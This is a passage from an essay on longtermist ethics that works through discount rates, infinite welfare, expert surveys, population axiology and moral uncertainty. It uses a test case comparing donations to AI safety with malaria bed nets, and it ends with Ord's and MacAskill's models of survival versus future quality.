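A more technical argument for discounting is that it can keep total welfare finite even if the future never ends. If happy people keep being born forever, total welfare is infinite whether or not someone saves another life, so adding up welfare implies that saving the life makes no difference. A constant discount rate makes the total finite, as long as welfare in each year stays within some limit. For example, 10⁸ lives a year forever, discounted at 1% a year, count as much as 10¹⁰ lives today.

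In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that any ranking of endless streams of welfare must favour earlier welfare if it meets a few reasonable-looking conditions. For example, small changes to a stream should not cause sudden jumps in its ranking, and delaying two streams by the same amount should not reverse their order. In a related result from 1965, Peter Diamond showed that no complete ranking without sudden jumps can both be unaffected by which generation gets which level of welfare and always place a stream higher after a change that helps some generation and harms none.

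An example shows why impartiality is hard to keep. Suppose good lives alternate with neutral ones in an endless row of people, and one neutral life becomes good. There are still infinitely many lives of each kind, so the new row can be rearranged to match the old one. If it never matters who has which life, however many people change places, the improvement has made the world no better.

In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) propose comparing outcomes person by person and adding up the differences. Suppose three people have welfare of 0, 1 and 1 under one option and 1, 0 and 0 under the other, while infinitely many other people fare the same either way. The differences are −1, +1 and +1, so the first option is better by one, even though both worlds contain infinite welfare. The method also works with probabilities, so a donor can compare nets with AI safety by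 looking only at the people whose prospects depend on how the $100 is spent, provided their number is finite.

The future population may be infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson think known physics probably limits people's predictable influence to a finite part of the universe, because nothing travels faster than light and the universe will eventually run down. But they can't rule out that distant descendants will create new universes, or computers that run infinitely many minds. Preventing extinction makes such futures slightly more likely, which would strengthen the case for longtermism if all the extra lives were good. If the new population contained infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, it is unclear whether raising its probability from 50% to 51% would be better, worse or neither.

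Some gaps in the ranking seem unavoidable. Tarsney and Wilkinson cite a theorem by William Zame about rankings that prefer a world in which everyone is better off and are indifferent when finitely many people swap places. Any such ranking must either leave some pairs of worlds uncompared or be impossible to write down explicitly. They still find an impartial view more plausible than the alternatives, but concede that nobody has found the right way to extend it to infinite worlds. They think an impartial view's failure to answer most real choices would be a good reason to give it up.

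Discounting for time does not solve the whole problem either. It does not help if the universe is infinite in space, and *On infinite ethics* points out that it can also fail if the future is infinite. If welfare doubles in every period while its weight halves, the discounted total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

Koopmans's result also requires only that the discount rate be above zero, so it weakens the case for longtermism less than it first appears to. With 10⁸ lives a year, a rate of 0.0001% a year would give an endless future a finite total value. Over the million years of the restricted estimate, the same rate would leave AI safety spending worth about 63 lives per $100.

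### What experts recommend

The economist Martin Weitzman had earlier asked more than 2,000 economists for a single discount rate to use for climate change. The answers ranged from −3% to 27%, and nobody could tell whether the respondents disagreed about ethics, growth or interest rates. Drupp and colleagues therefore asked for each part of the Ramsey rule separately, and for an overall rate. They asked respondents to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects whose effects would last more than a century.

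Drupp and colleagues contacted 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000, and used responses from 197, of whom 185 gave numbers. The overall discount rates ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. The question on pure time preference got 180 answers. Zero was the most common, but the median was 0.5%, the mean 1.1% and the highest 8%. About 38% chose a rate between 0% and 0.1%. Drupp and colleagues concluded that their results did not support the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's claim of broad consensus on a rate at or near zero.

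In a follow-up, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers. Of the 46 they identified with relevant publications, 29 responded. Among the philosophers who gave a rate of pure time preference, 64% chose exactly zero, compared with 25% of the economists. But only 15 philosophers gave any numbers, so that 64% represents fewer than ten people. Many of the others objected to the method and preferred to think about the rights of future people or what the present generation owes them.

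Economists and philosophers nevertheless agreed on an overall rate of around 2%, and their median views led to nearly the same climate policy, because the philosophers' higher *η* roughly offset their lower *δ*. That agreement does not extend to the test case, because only *δ* matters for lives. The answer there depends on whether *δ* is 0%, the philosophers' median, or 0.5%, the economists' median.

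| Yearly rate of pure time preference | Example | Lives per $100 for AI safety, restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Median philosopher | 100 |
| 0.1% | Stern's allowance for extinction | 0.1 |
| 0.5% | Median economist | 0.02 |
| 1% | Illustration used above | 0.01 |
| 1.5% | Nordhaus | 0.007 |
| Any of these | Bed nets, for comparison | 0.025 |

At the median economist's rate, nets are the better choice, but only just, and that rate may overstate how much economists discount welfare just because it comes later. One economist told Drupp and colleagues that the rate should reflect a catastrophic risk of "0.2% or so", which is a prediction about whether people will exist, not a judgement about how much they matter. The questions also concerned public investments, and some respondents based their answers on how people actually behave. The survey therefore doesn't directly measure whether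 economists think a death in 2500 matters less than a death today.

A donor who is unsure about the rate might average over the possibilities. Someone 99% confident in a rate of 1% and 1% confident in a rate of zero would get an average of about one life per $100, forty times as many lives per dollar as nets. Nearly all of that average would come from the 1% chance that later lives count in full. Philosophers dispute whether it makes sense to average across moral views like this. If it does, a donor would have to be extremely confident in a positive rate for the average to favour nets.

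### Caring more about people close to us

Someone can reject pure time preference and still think that people may favour those they are close to. Parents who put their own child first do not believe that other children matter less in themselves. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that plausible accounts of partiality, such as Kieran Setiya's, might give extra weight to one's contemporaries, but doubt the extra weight would be enough to undermine longtermism.

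Mogensen develops an idea he calls discounting for kinship. Most people think it is permissible to care more for their children than for their grandchildren, and more for their grandchildren than for remote descendants. Since kinship weakens with each generation, the weight we give to each generation's welfare could fall too. Parfit had objected that special relationships make no difference when it comes to inflicting serious harm. Mogensen finds that hard to believe, because most people would see a much stronger reason not to divert a runaway trolley towards their own child than towards a stranger's.

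Parfit's other objection limits the discount, because even our most distant descendants should not count for less than strangers alive now. At a constant discount rate of 1.5% a year, one person today would outweigh 1,710 people in 500 years. To justify that by kinship, we would also have to value one of our own above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive. The yearly rate therefore has to fall towards zero, and Mogensen suggests that a future person's welfare should never count for less than 1/500 of our own.

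Even if the donor applied that minimum weight to every future life from the start, AI safety would be worth 0.2 lives per $100, eight times as much as nets. Nets would be worth more only if the weight fell below 1/4,000.

It is also doubtful that kinship favours nets at all. A donor in Canada is usually no more closely related to a child in the Congo today than to a child born there in 300 years. Mogensen raises the same difficulty for rich countries choosing between giving aid now and cutting emissions to help poor countries later. He answers by treating everyone alive today as one group. If two parents, each with one child, can together save exactly two of three drowning children, they have most reason as a pair to save their own two, even though neither has a special tie to the other's child. Similarly, the present generation as a whole might have a special reason to care about the next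 generation, its children. Riedener doubts that it makes sense to call generations related in this way, and a single donor may not see why the group's reasons should determine how to spend $100.

The same limit applies to other relationships. Riedener considers gratitude, compensation and friendship, all of which might connect us more closely to people alive now. But we still owe a great deal to strangers who have never helped us and whom we have never harmed. If future people count for as much as those strangers, they still outweigh people alive now because there are so many more of them.

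Riedener therefore proposes two reasons to care less about people in the far future than about living strangers. The first concerns authenticity. Riedener describes a Zen teacher who feels at home only in her dance classes. Her life seems inauthentic because she teaches meditation without really appreciating its value. People in a million years may have friendships, art and virtues that we cannot imagine, so devoting our lives to them might be inauthentic in a similar way. The second reason is that helping such remote people, by such indirect means, adds less meaning to our lives than helping people now. Riedener concludes that we should often act for our contemporaries even when acting for the far future would do more expected good, though we should probably still do much more for the far future than we do.

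Both reasons concern what people should do, not which outcome would be better. They also depend on Riedener's assumptions that things like friendship and achievement are part of a good life, whatever the person's attitude to them, and that far-future lives will be radically unlike ours. The strangeness presumably grows with time, and Riedener has in mind people who live 10,000 or 100,000 years from now. But the donor in the test case could ignore everyone born more than 10,000 years from now, and AI safety would still be worth about one life per $100, forty times as much as nets.

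## Deciding whether it is good that more people exist

A discount rate sets how much a future life counts if someone lives it. Preventing extinction also affects whether future people exist, and the calculations so far have assumed that an additional happy life makes the world better. Greaves and MacAskill make this assumption to get numbers, but say their wider argument doesn't depend on it. The case for work whose main benefit is preventing extinction depends on it almost entirely.

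In the test case, $100 for AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻¹². If only the roughly eight billion people now alive count, and the catastrophe would kill them all, the donation saves 0.008 lives in expectation, about a third of the 0.025 that nets save. That result is sensitive to the 0.1% risk, which Greaves and MacAskill chose as a cautious figure. With their other inputs unchanged, AI safety saves more present lives than nets once the risk exceeds about 0.3%. But the benefit would then fall almost entirely within a century, so this reason to fund AI safety would not depend on the far future.

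### Total, average and critical-level views

A population axiology ranks outcomes from better to worse even when they contain different people or different numbers of people. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, surveys the main candidates and finds a serious objection to each. An example shows how far apart they are. Suppose ten billion people live at welfare 70, on a scale where a life at zero is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. One of three things then happens:

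- A: nobody follows.
- B: 10¹⁴ people follow, at welfare 50.
- C: 10¹⁴ people follow, at welfare 80.

The first ten billion fare equally well in all three, so the example leaves out the deaths that a real extinction would involve.

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. A contains 7 × 10¹¹ units, B about 5 × 10¹⁵ and C about 8 × 10¹⁵, so C is best and A is by far the worst. The view is attractive because it is simple. If a life worth living is a good thing, more such lives are better, however many other people exist.

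The total view's worst implication is what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. For any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. A trillion people at welfare 1, for example, have more total welfare than ten billion at 70. Parfit pictured such lives as containing no suffering, but nothing better than muzak and potatoes. Most people accept some trade-off between numbers and quality. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, points out that almost everyone would prefer today's world to one containing a single, slightly happier person. The objection is that the total view takes this trade-off too far.

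The average view avoids this by ranking outcomes by welfare per person. The average is 70 in A, about 50 in B and just under 80 in C, so humanity's survival is good if later people live at 80 and bad if they live at 50. But adding happy people can lower the average more than adding a miserable one. If a hundred people live at 70, one extra person at −30, whose life is worse than nothing, lowers the average to 69, while a hundred extra people at 50 lower it to 60. The average view therefore implies that it would be better to add the miserable person, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion.

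Parfit also imagined a world where nearly everyone lives in torment and any new children would suffer slightly less. On the average view, having those children would be an improvement. Most philosophers find that absurd, though other people may be less sure. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) reports that non-philosophers tended to judge the additions good when he and his colleagues showed them concrete populations of this kind. When asked about the idea in the abstract, similar respondents leaned only mildly against it.

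The critical-level view adds up welfare across people, as the total view does, but first subtracts a fixed level from each person's welfare. An extra life therefore improves the world only if its welfare exceeds that level. With a critical level of 60, each person in B counts for −10 and each later person in C for +20. The totals are 10¹¹ for A, about −10¹⁵ for B and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for C.

With a critical level of 60, no number of lives barely worth living could outweigh ten billion excellent ones. But this view still leads to the sadistic conclusion, because adding ten people at 50 makes the world worse by 100, while adding one person at −30 makes it worse by only 90. A lower critical level would make such cases less shocking, but it would also bring back something close to the repugnant conclusion, in which a vast population just above the critical level is better than any smaller one,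 however happy.

One compromise between the total and average views is the variable value view, which multiplies an outcome's average welfare by a weight that grows with population but levels off. C is still the best outcome on this view. B is better than A only if the weight for 10¹⁴ people is at least 40% greater than the weight for ten billion, and the general view doesn't specify how fast the weight should level off.

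### Counting only effects on people

On all these views, adding a sufficiently happy person can make the world better. Many people find that hard to accept. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that "we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, explains the appeal of this view in terms of complaints. Someone created to live in misery has a complaint against whoever created them, whereas a happy person who is never created doesn't exist to complain.

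The asymmetry is the view that there is a reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The usual motivation for the asymmetry, which also lies behind person-affecting views, assumes that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Hilary Greaves on Pascal’s mugging, strong longtermism*, Greaves argues that philosophers have accepted this assumption too quickly.

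The simplest person-affecting view counts only people who exist now. On this view, A, B and C are equally good, since the present ten billion live at 70 in each. But the view also implies that a future in which everyone is blissful is no better than an equally large one in which everyone suffers terribly. Counting only the people who will exist whatever we choose has a similar flaw, because it ignores everyone whose existence depends on the choice, even when much could be done for them.

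A more careful version counts everybody but treats adding a good life as neutral. John Broome showed that "neutral" must mean that the worlds with and without the extra life are incomparable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good either. Suppose instead that adding a good life left a world exactly as good as before. If worlds B and C each added the same person to world A, both would be exactly as good as A, and therefore as good as each other, even if that person were much happier in C.

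Another approach is to minimise harm, where a person's harm is the gap between their welfare and the most they could have had. If the same later people live in B and C, each is 30 units worse off in B, for a total of 3 × 10¹⁵ units of harm. A and C contain no harm, and neither would B if C were not available. So whether it is wrong to bring about B depends on whether there was a better way to create the same people. This also means a parent might have to avoid having a very happy child because the child could have been happier.

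### The non-identity problem

A woman who wants a child has a temporary illness. If she conceives now, her child will have a painful condition but a life well worth living, at welfare 50. If she waits three months, she will have a healthy child at 80. Almost everyone thinks she should wait. But the later child would come from a different egg and sperm and would be a different person. The first child can't complain that she should have waited, because if she had, that child would never have existed.

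Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It troubles person-affecting views because having the child now seems worse than waiting, although it is worse for nobody. The problem is much more common than the example suggests because, as Thomas notes, most of what people do eventually changes who is born. A large energy programme, for instance, alters where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so that after some generations nobody alive would have existed without it.

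Thomas distinguishes two responses. On a narrow view, we have no reason to improve the future by replacing happy people with different, happier ones, so C is not better than B unless the same people live in both. On a wide view, the 10¹⁴ people in one outcome count as counterparts of the 10¹⁴ in the other, whoever they are, so C is better. The wide view gives the intuitive answer but loses much of the original motivation, since there is still no victim in B.

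| View | A: nobody follows | B: 10¹⁴ at 50 | C: 10¹⁴ at 80 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 7 × 10¹¹ | 5.0007 × 10¹⁵ | 8.0007 × 10¹⁵ | C, then B, then A |
| Average | 70 | 50.002 | 79.999 | C, then A, then B |
| Critical level of 60 | 10¹¹ | −9.999 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0001 × 10¹⁵ | C, then A, then B |
| Variable value | Depends on weight | Depends on weight | Depends on weight | C first; the order of A and B varies |
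| Present people only | 7 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹¹ | All equal |
| Neutral, narrow | No value | No value | No value | A incomparable with both; C better than B only if the people are the same |
| Neutral, wide | No value | No value | No value | A incomparable with both; C better than B |

The asymmetry gives the same results as neutrality in this example because every life in it is good. If the followers in B lived at −50, that would count in favour of A under the asymmetry.

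### Why no view satisfies everyone

Parfit hoped that someone would eventually find a theory without any of these implications, which he called Theory X. Several philosophers have since proved that there is no such theory, if it has to satisfy certain conditions that most people find compelling. A simple version of the reasoning starts with ten people at welfare 70:

1. Raise those ten people to 71 and add 990 others at welfare 1. Everyone who already existed is better off and the newcomers have lives worth living, so this seems to be an improvement.
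2. Now give all 1,000 people welfare 2. Total welfare rises from 1,700 to 2,000, and everyone is equal. This seems to be an improvement too.
3. If each step is an improvement, 1,000 people at welfare 2 are better than ten people at welfare 70.

With larger numbers, the same steps lead to the repugnant conclusion. Anyone who wants to avoid it must reject one of the steps or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

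The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several more general theorems of this kind, each showing that no ranking of populations can meet all of a given set of conditions. Some of these theorems replace the assumption that adding good lives is harmless with a ban on the sadistic conclusion, so rejecting the first step above is not enough to avoid the problem. According to Greaves, every such theorem includes a condition that rules out the repugnant conclusion or something close to it. The total view violates that condition but none of the others. Arrhenius also proved versions about what people ought to choose, so someone who refuses to rank outcomes faces much the same problem.

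A ranking of populations can avoid the repugnant conclusion without condemning the addition of good lives, but the known example can favour inequality. Theodore Sider, who offered it only as a counterexample, described a ranking that gives the happiest person full weight and each less happy person progressively less, so that even an infinite number of lives at a low level adds up to a modest sum. On this ranking, moving 40 units from someone at 100 to someone at 20 makes things worse, although it leaves both at 60.

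Some philosophers respond that the repugnant conclusion is less bad than it looks and that our intuitions about it are biased. Others question whether "better than" is precise enough for the proofs to work. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, argues that some of the theorems have little more force than the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap.

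In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and 28 co-authors, including Broome, Greaves, MacAskill and the Australian philosopher Katie Steele, published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics. They did not endorse the total view, but they denied that this implication is a decisive objection to it, as many had thought.

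### Greedy neutrality

Neutrality seems to give critics of longtermism an easy way to reject it. The philosopher Kieran Setiya argued in a review of MacAskill's book that if extra lives do not in themselves make the world better, small risks of extinction no longer outweigh every other concern. Steele (2022) replies in *Neutrality about creating good lives* that neutrality has far-reaching consequences of its own, because of a feature that Broome called greediness.

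Mogensen imagines one person living alone at welfare 5. Adding a second person at welfare 1 is neutral, so it does not make the world worse. But two people at welfare 4 are better than one at 5 and one at 1, since they are equal and have more welfare in total. So two people at 4 can't be worse than the first person alone at 5, even though the first person has lost a unit of welfare and the only other change, adding a second person, is supposedly neutral.

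Steele generalises this. If neutrality applies to extra lives and total welfare decides between populations of the same size, enough additional people can offset any loss to people alive now. This rules out both the longtermist's claim that the sacrifice makes the world better and the critic's claim that it makes the world worse.

Greediness also cancels gains. Suppose that in B the first ten billion people lived at 90 instead of 70. This outcome would still not be better than A, because it would have less total welfare than one in which they stayed at 70 and their 10¹⁴ successors lived at 50.003, and neutrality implies that even the outcome with more total welfare is no better than A. For the same reason, Steele argues, neutrality plausibly makes world peace incomparable with human extinction, despite all that people now alive would gain from peace. Steele finds this more disturbing than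 the licence to sacrifice present people.

These results undermine the claim that neutrality is common sense about the future, but part of Setiya's objection survives. The longtermist argument requires extinction to be enormously worse than survival because of the people who would never live, and on a neutral view it is not enormously worse for that reason. According to an abstract of Steele's talk from the Institute for Futures Studies (2022), critics should instead challenge longtermism's factual assumptions, such as those about how much anyone can change the far future.

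### The asymmetry under uncertainty

The asymmetry has often seemed to favour extinction. Any long future will contain some miserable lives, and if those count against it while the happy lives count for nothing, the future as a whole seems bad. Mogensen objects that this inference assumes that something bad plus something neutral must be bad, which greedy neutrality denies. Someone who accepts the asymmetry therefore need not welcome extinction. But they will also find it hard to show that extinction would be worse than survival, because the neutral lives may cancel whatever else is good about humanity's survival.

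The asymmetry by itself does not cover risk, which real choices involve. Thomas imagines deciding whether to create a child who will have a wonderful life (welfare 100) if a coin lands heads or tails, and a slightly bad life (welfare −1) if it lands on its edge. If only possible harms counted, it would be wrong to create this child, or any child, since any child might have a bad life. Thomas suggests asking instead whether the life is good in expectation.

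Thomas then shows how to extend a theory about certain outcomes to uncertain ones. The proof uses three principles, each of which describes a change that should not affect what we ought to choose:

- For one person, two equally likely states of the world swap places, so that whatever each option would have given that person on heads it now gives on tails, and the reverse.
- Within a single state, two people exchange everything that the options would give them.
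- Every person gains the same number of exact copies, whose interests match their own.

Anyone who accepts these principles and knows what to do in every choice without risk can work out what to do in every choice that involves risk. For example, if they maximise total welfare when outcomes are certain, the principles imply that they should maximise expected total welfare when outcomes are uncertain.

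For choices without risk, Thomas distinguishes "hard" views from "soft" ones. Hard views forbid making existing people worse off merely to create happy people. Soft views hold that the good lives created can justify doing so but can never require it. The published version of the paper, *The asymmetry, uncertainty, and the long term* (Thomas 2022), gives new arguments for the soft position.

Verdicts about pairs of options can also form a cycle. Suppose that in the first outcome, one person lives alone with a welfare of 100. In the second, that person and two others have 105 each. In the third, the first person has 95 and the other two have 125 each. On a hard view, we ought to choose the second outcome over the first, the third over the second, and the first over the third. Thomas deals with this by adapting a vote-counting method so that stronger reasons override weaker ones when the verdicts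 conflict.

Thomas applies four versions of the asymmetry (hard and soft, narrow and wide) to a stylised choice about the future. Left alone, humanity will probably have a great future of 10²⁰ very good lives, but there is a small chance of extinction and an equally small chance of a drab future in which lives are barely worth living on average. At the same cost to people now alive, we can remove the risk of extinction or the risk of the drab future. Both soft views permit either choice, while both hard views require us to remove the risk of the drab future. None of the four requires us to prevent extinction, and Thomas thinks it would be difficult to adjust the example so that any did.

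All four also forbid doing nothing, which surprised Thomas. They do so because the drab future is assumed to contain many bad lives among the good ones, and the expected suffering in those lives outweighs the burden on present people. The asymmetry therefore leaves a strong reason to improve the lives people will lead, even if it gives no reason to ensure that more people exist.

Suppose that AI safety in the test case only prevents extinction. A soft view would let the donor choose either option, since the good lives that might follow can offset the stronger claims of the children that nets would save. A hard view would require the donor to choose nets, at least if the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, because nets save 0.025 existing lives and AI safety saves 0.008.

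### Whether a world without people would be worse

This section has so far counted only people, but animals outnumber them and human activity affects both. Mogensen examines what each view would imply about extinction if animals counted too. Numbers of wild vertebrates have fallen by an average of 28% on land and 22% at sea over about forty years. If those animals have lives barely worth living, on the total view we must weigh many good human lives against far more animal lives of near-zero value, the same kind of trade-off as in the repugnant conclusion. Farm animals raise the opposite worry. The United States produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and many people believe their lives are worse than nothing.

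One version of the total view avoids both trade-offs by giving goods such as autonomy, art and scientific understanding absolute priority over simple pleasures and pains. No number of mildly bad chicken lives could then outweigh the best human ones. Mogensen considers it a way to resist some arguments for extinction, though whether it succeeds depends largely on how bad a chicken's life is.

If the critical level is high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion, most animals probably fall below it, even those whose lives are worth living. On the critical-level view, their existence then makes the world worse, so the destruction of wildlife hardly counts against humanity. Some defenders of the view propose a lower level for simpler species. But if the level for ants were zero, enough barely contented ants would be better than any human civilisation.

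On the average view, the value of humanity's survival depends on lives that nobody can now affect. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2022) contrasts this view with additive views, such as the total and critical-level views. Additive views sum the value of each life separately, so they tend to give survival great importance. Mogensen describes one of the paper's results, that when the unaffected population is large enough, the average view behaves like a critical-level view whose critical level is that population's average welfare.

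The example above left out everyone who lived before the first ten billion people. If 100 billion earlier people had lived at an average of 10, the average in A would be about 15 instead of 70, and B, at about 50, would be much better than A. Including every wild animal that has ever lived might push the average below zero. Adding people would then be good even if their lives were slightly worse than nothing. A donor who holds the average view would therefore need to know how well past animals lived, including dinosaurs, before deciding how to give.

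Equality might also count against survival, since more people means more pairs of people who are unequal through no fault of their own. That argument depends on adding up every inequality and giving no credit for equality. If each pair of equals also counts in an outcome's favour, a larger population can be better in terms of equality. According to Qureshi and Wiblin's summary of an interview recorded in December 2025, Mogensen takes the philosophical arguments for extinction seriously but concludes that we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

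### Uncertainty between the views

Few people who study these views are certain of any one of them. A donor could average across them, weighting each by its probability, as with discount rates. Here too, a small chance that future lives count in full can greatly affect the result. On the restricted estimate, a donor otherwise sure that only present people count should prefer nets only if they give the total view a probability below about 1 in 6,000.

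Greaves and Toby Ord showed in 2017 that this is a general pattern. As the number of lives at stake grows, averaging pushes people towards whatever the total and critical-level views recommend, even if they think those views are probably false. Averaging does not always favour survival, however. If someone divides their confidence equally between the total view and a critical level of 60, their effective critical level is 30, so B is better than A. If they are 90% confident in the critical level of 60, their effective level is 54, and B is worse.

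These calculations assume that a unit of welfare is worth the same on each view, which is harder to justify when the views measure different things. Moving from A to B adds 5 × 10¹⁵ units of welfare on the total view but lowers average welfare by 20 points on the average view. We could compare these changes by assuming that giving each of ten billion people one more unit matters equally on both views. The loss is then equivalent to 2 × 10¹¹ units, and the gain is 25,000 times as large. If we instead make this assumption for a population of 10¹⁴, the loss is equivalent to 2 × 10¹⁵ units, and anyone more than about 71% confident in the average view should prefer A. Neither view determines which comparison is right. A neutral view is even harder to include, because it gives no number for the difference between A and B, and Broome's argument shows that we can't treat the difference as zero.

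Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject the whole approach, arguing that uncertainty about morality does not affect what we ought to do in the way that uncertainty about facts does. For example, someone sincerely convinced of a monstrous moral theory does not seem to act rightly by following it. A simpler alternative is to act on whichever view seems most likely, which avoids comparing units across views but ignores how much is at stake. A donor 51% confident in neutrality would then disregard a 49% chance that extinction would lose 10¹⁴ lives' worth of value.

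## Comparing longer survival with a better future

Longtermists can try to make it more likely that people exist in the far future, or they can try to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway, for example by making a permanent dictatorship less likely. Someone who doubts that adding happy people makes the world better can still value the second aim.

The case for the second route needs weaker assumptions about population ethics than the case for preventing extinction. In the earlier example, the second route changes the future from B, where 10¹⁴ later people live at welfare 50, to C, where the same number live at 80. Most views of population ethics rank C above B, including the wide person-affecting view. On the person-affecting view that counts only people alive now, C is no better than B. On the narrow view, C is better only if the same people live in both, which almost no policy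 aimed at the far future could ensure. But someone who combines the narrow view with the asymmetry still has a reason to prevent miserable lives.

### The future as an area under a curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws humanity's future as a curve whose height *v*(*t*) is the value humanity produces per year at time *t*. The total value of the future is the area under the curve from today until humanity's end. This equals the average height *v̄* multiplied by the duration *τ*:

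*V* = ∫ *v*(*t*) d*t* = *v̄τ*

The framework assumes that we can add up value and assign each part of it to a particular time. The total and critical-level views meet these conditions, as do some person-affecting views. A view that averages welfare over everyone who ever lives does not, because it makes the value of adding a life now depend on how people fare in other centuries.

Ord defines four simple ways to change the curve:

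- An advancement brings every later stage forward by the same amount of time, so that humanity reaches in 2100 the level it would otherwise have reached in 2101.
- A speed-up permanently raises the pace of change, so that humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.
- A gain raises the value of every year by the same fixed amount.
- An enhancement raises the value of every year by the same percentage.

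Suppose humanity produces 1 unit of value this year, the yearly amount rises in a straight line to 19 over a million years, and humanity then ends. The average is 10 units a year, so the total is ten million.

| Change | Value added | In the example | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | (*v*(*τ*) − *v*(0)) × 1 year | 18 | A higher final value compared with today's |
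| Speed-up of 1% | (*v*(*τ*) − *v̄*) × (1 − 1/1.01) × *τ* | About 90,000 | Duration, and a final value further above the average |
| Gain of 0.01 units a year | 0.01 × *τ* | 10,000 | Duration |
| Enhancement of 1% | 0.01 × *v̄τ* | 100,000 | Duration and average value |
| Chance of survival up from 80% to 81% | 0.0125 × *v̄τ* | 125,000 | Duration and average value |

The last row is for comparison. Going from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, so it does as much good as a 1.25% enhancement.

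Advancing all progress by a year adds so little because it only replaces one year at today's level with one extra year at the final level, however long the future lasts. Ord thinks this might take an effort comparable to a year's work by everyone alive.

The first two rows also assume that humanity's end date is fixed, as it would be if the Sun caused our extinction. But progress might bring that date forward. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* gives the example of a technology that inevitably causes extinction soon after its discovery. In that case, the advancement only removes a year at today's level, which loses 1 unit, while the speed-up loses about 99,000 units.

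An improvement also counts as permanent only if it would never have happened otherwise. Agriculture began independently in at least five parts of the world, so its first inventors probably only made it happen sooner. Ord considers this a serious problem for many proposed enhancements. The problem is less serious for improving society's values just before they become locked in, and for preventing extinction, which nobody could later reverse.

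In the test case, enhancing the future by one part in a trillion would do about as much good as the 10⁻¹² reduction in risk that $100 for AI safety buys. A donor who thinks extra lives are neutral could still value the enhancement, but would need a reason to believe $100 can buy one.

### The argument of *Better Futures*

An enhancement and a reduction in extinction risk both multiply the value of the whole future, so which does more good depends on how much room there is to improve each factor. William MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, examined this question in their 2025 essay series *Better Futures*.

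In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) treat the future's expected value as roughly the product of two numbers. The first, Surviving, is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether from extinction or from a takeover by AI systems that create nothing of value. The second, Flourishing, is how good the future will be if humanity survives, as a percentage of the best feasible future.

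*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best attainable if humanity survives. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, with survival still at 80%, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. The problem of quality is therefore 36 times as large, and raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk to survival.

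On this model, quality is the larger problem whenever the chance of survival is higher than the quality percentage. A commenter on MacAskill's forum post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025) argued that the danger from AI is much too great to call survival nearly certain. But someone who puts survival at 50% and quality at 10% would still gain 45 points from perfecting quality and only 5 from making survival certain. The estimate of quality matters more than the estimate of survival. With an expected quality of 90% and an 80% chance of survival, perfecting quality would add 8 points, while making survival certain would add 18.

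MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend a low estimate in two of the later essays. They argue that the best futures are a narrow target and that future people are unlikely to converge on it. Medieval peasants imagined a land of plenty called Cockaigne. MacAskill suggests that they might think today's rich countries had achieved it, although these countries are far from perfect. What we would call utopia might similarly be only a small fraction as good as the best possible future.

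A future that scores a low percentage can still be very good. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse pointed out that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could still be far better than today's world, with joy and freedom that are entirely real. Moorhouse also described people who would consider a future great as long as their own part of it goes well and nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. People with this view would rate the future's quality much higher than 10%, and much of the 72-point gain would disappear.

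### Whether quality is as easy to change

The 72 points measure the size of the whole problem, and no donor can solve all of it. With MacAskill's numbers, raising quality by one percentage point adds 0.8 points of expected value, and raising the chance of survival by one point adds 0.1. Work on survival is therefore the better use of money if a given sum would raise the chance of survival by more than eight times as many points as it would raise quality.

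Nobody has measured that ratio. MacAskill says the strongest argument against his view is that the quality of the future is hard to improve, so he claims only that improving it and ensuring survival are of roughly similar priority. He suggests preventing small groups from using AI to concentrate power, giving AI systems good values that they can reflect on, and making good decisions about space and the rights of digital beings.

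MacAskill expects the first efforts to improve the quality of the future to achieve more because so few people work on it. Most people badly want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, and he estimates that Americans together would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of one that killed everyone. Few care whether people in thousands of years will be making a subtle moral mistake. One commenter replied that survival can be neglected too, since a company may see little point in avoiding dangerous AI work if its rivals will do it anyway.

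It can also be hard to tell which changes would improve the future. Another commenter noted that giving digital beings rights might protect them from harm but could quickly leave humans outnumbered and powerless. The commenter thought preventing extinction was often one of the more reliable ways to do good. MacAskill argues that a world that narrowly escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future is likely to be worse than average. A third commenter objected that competition between scientists, companies and countries has often produced better results than coordination, so a world under a single power might be safer but worse to live in.

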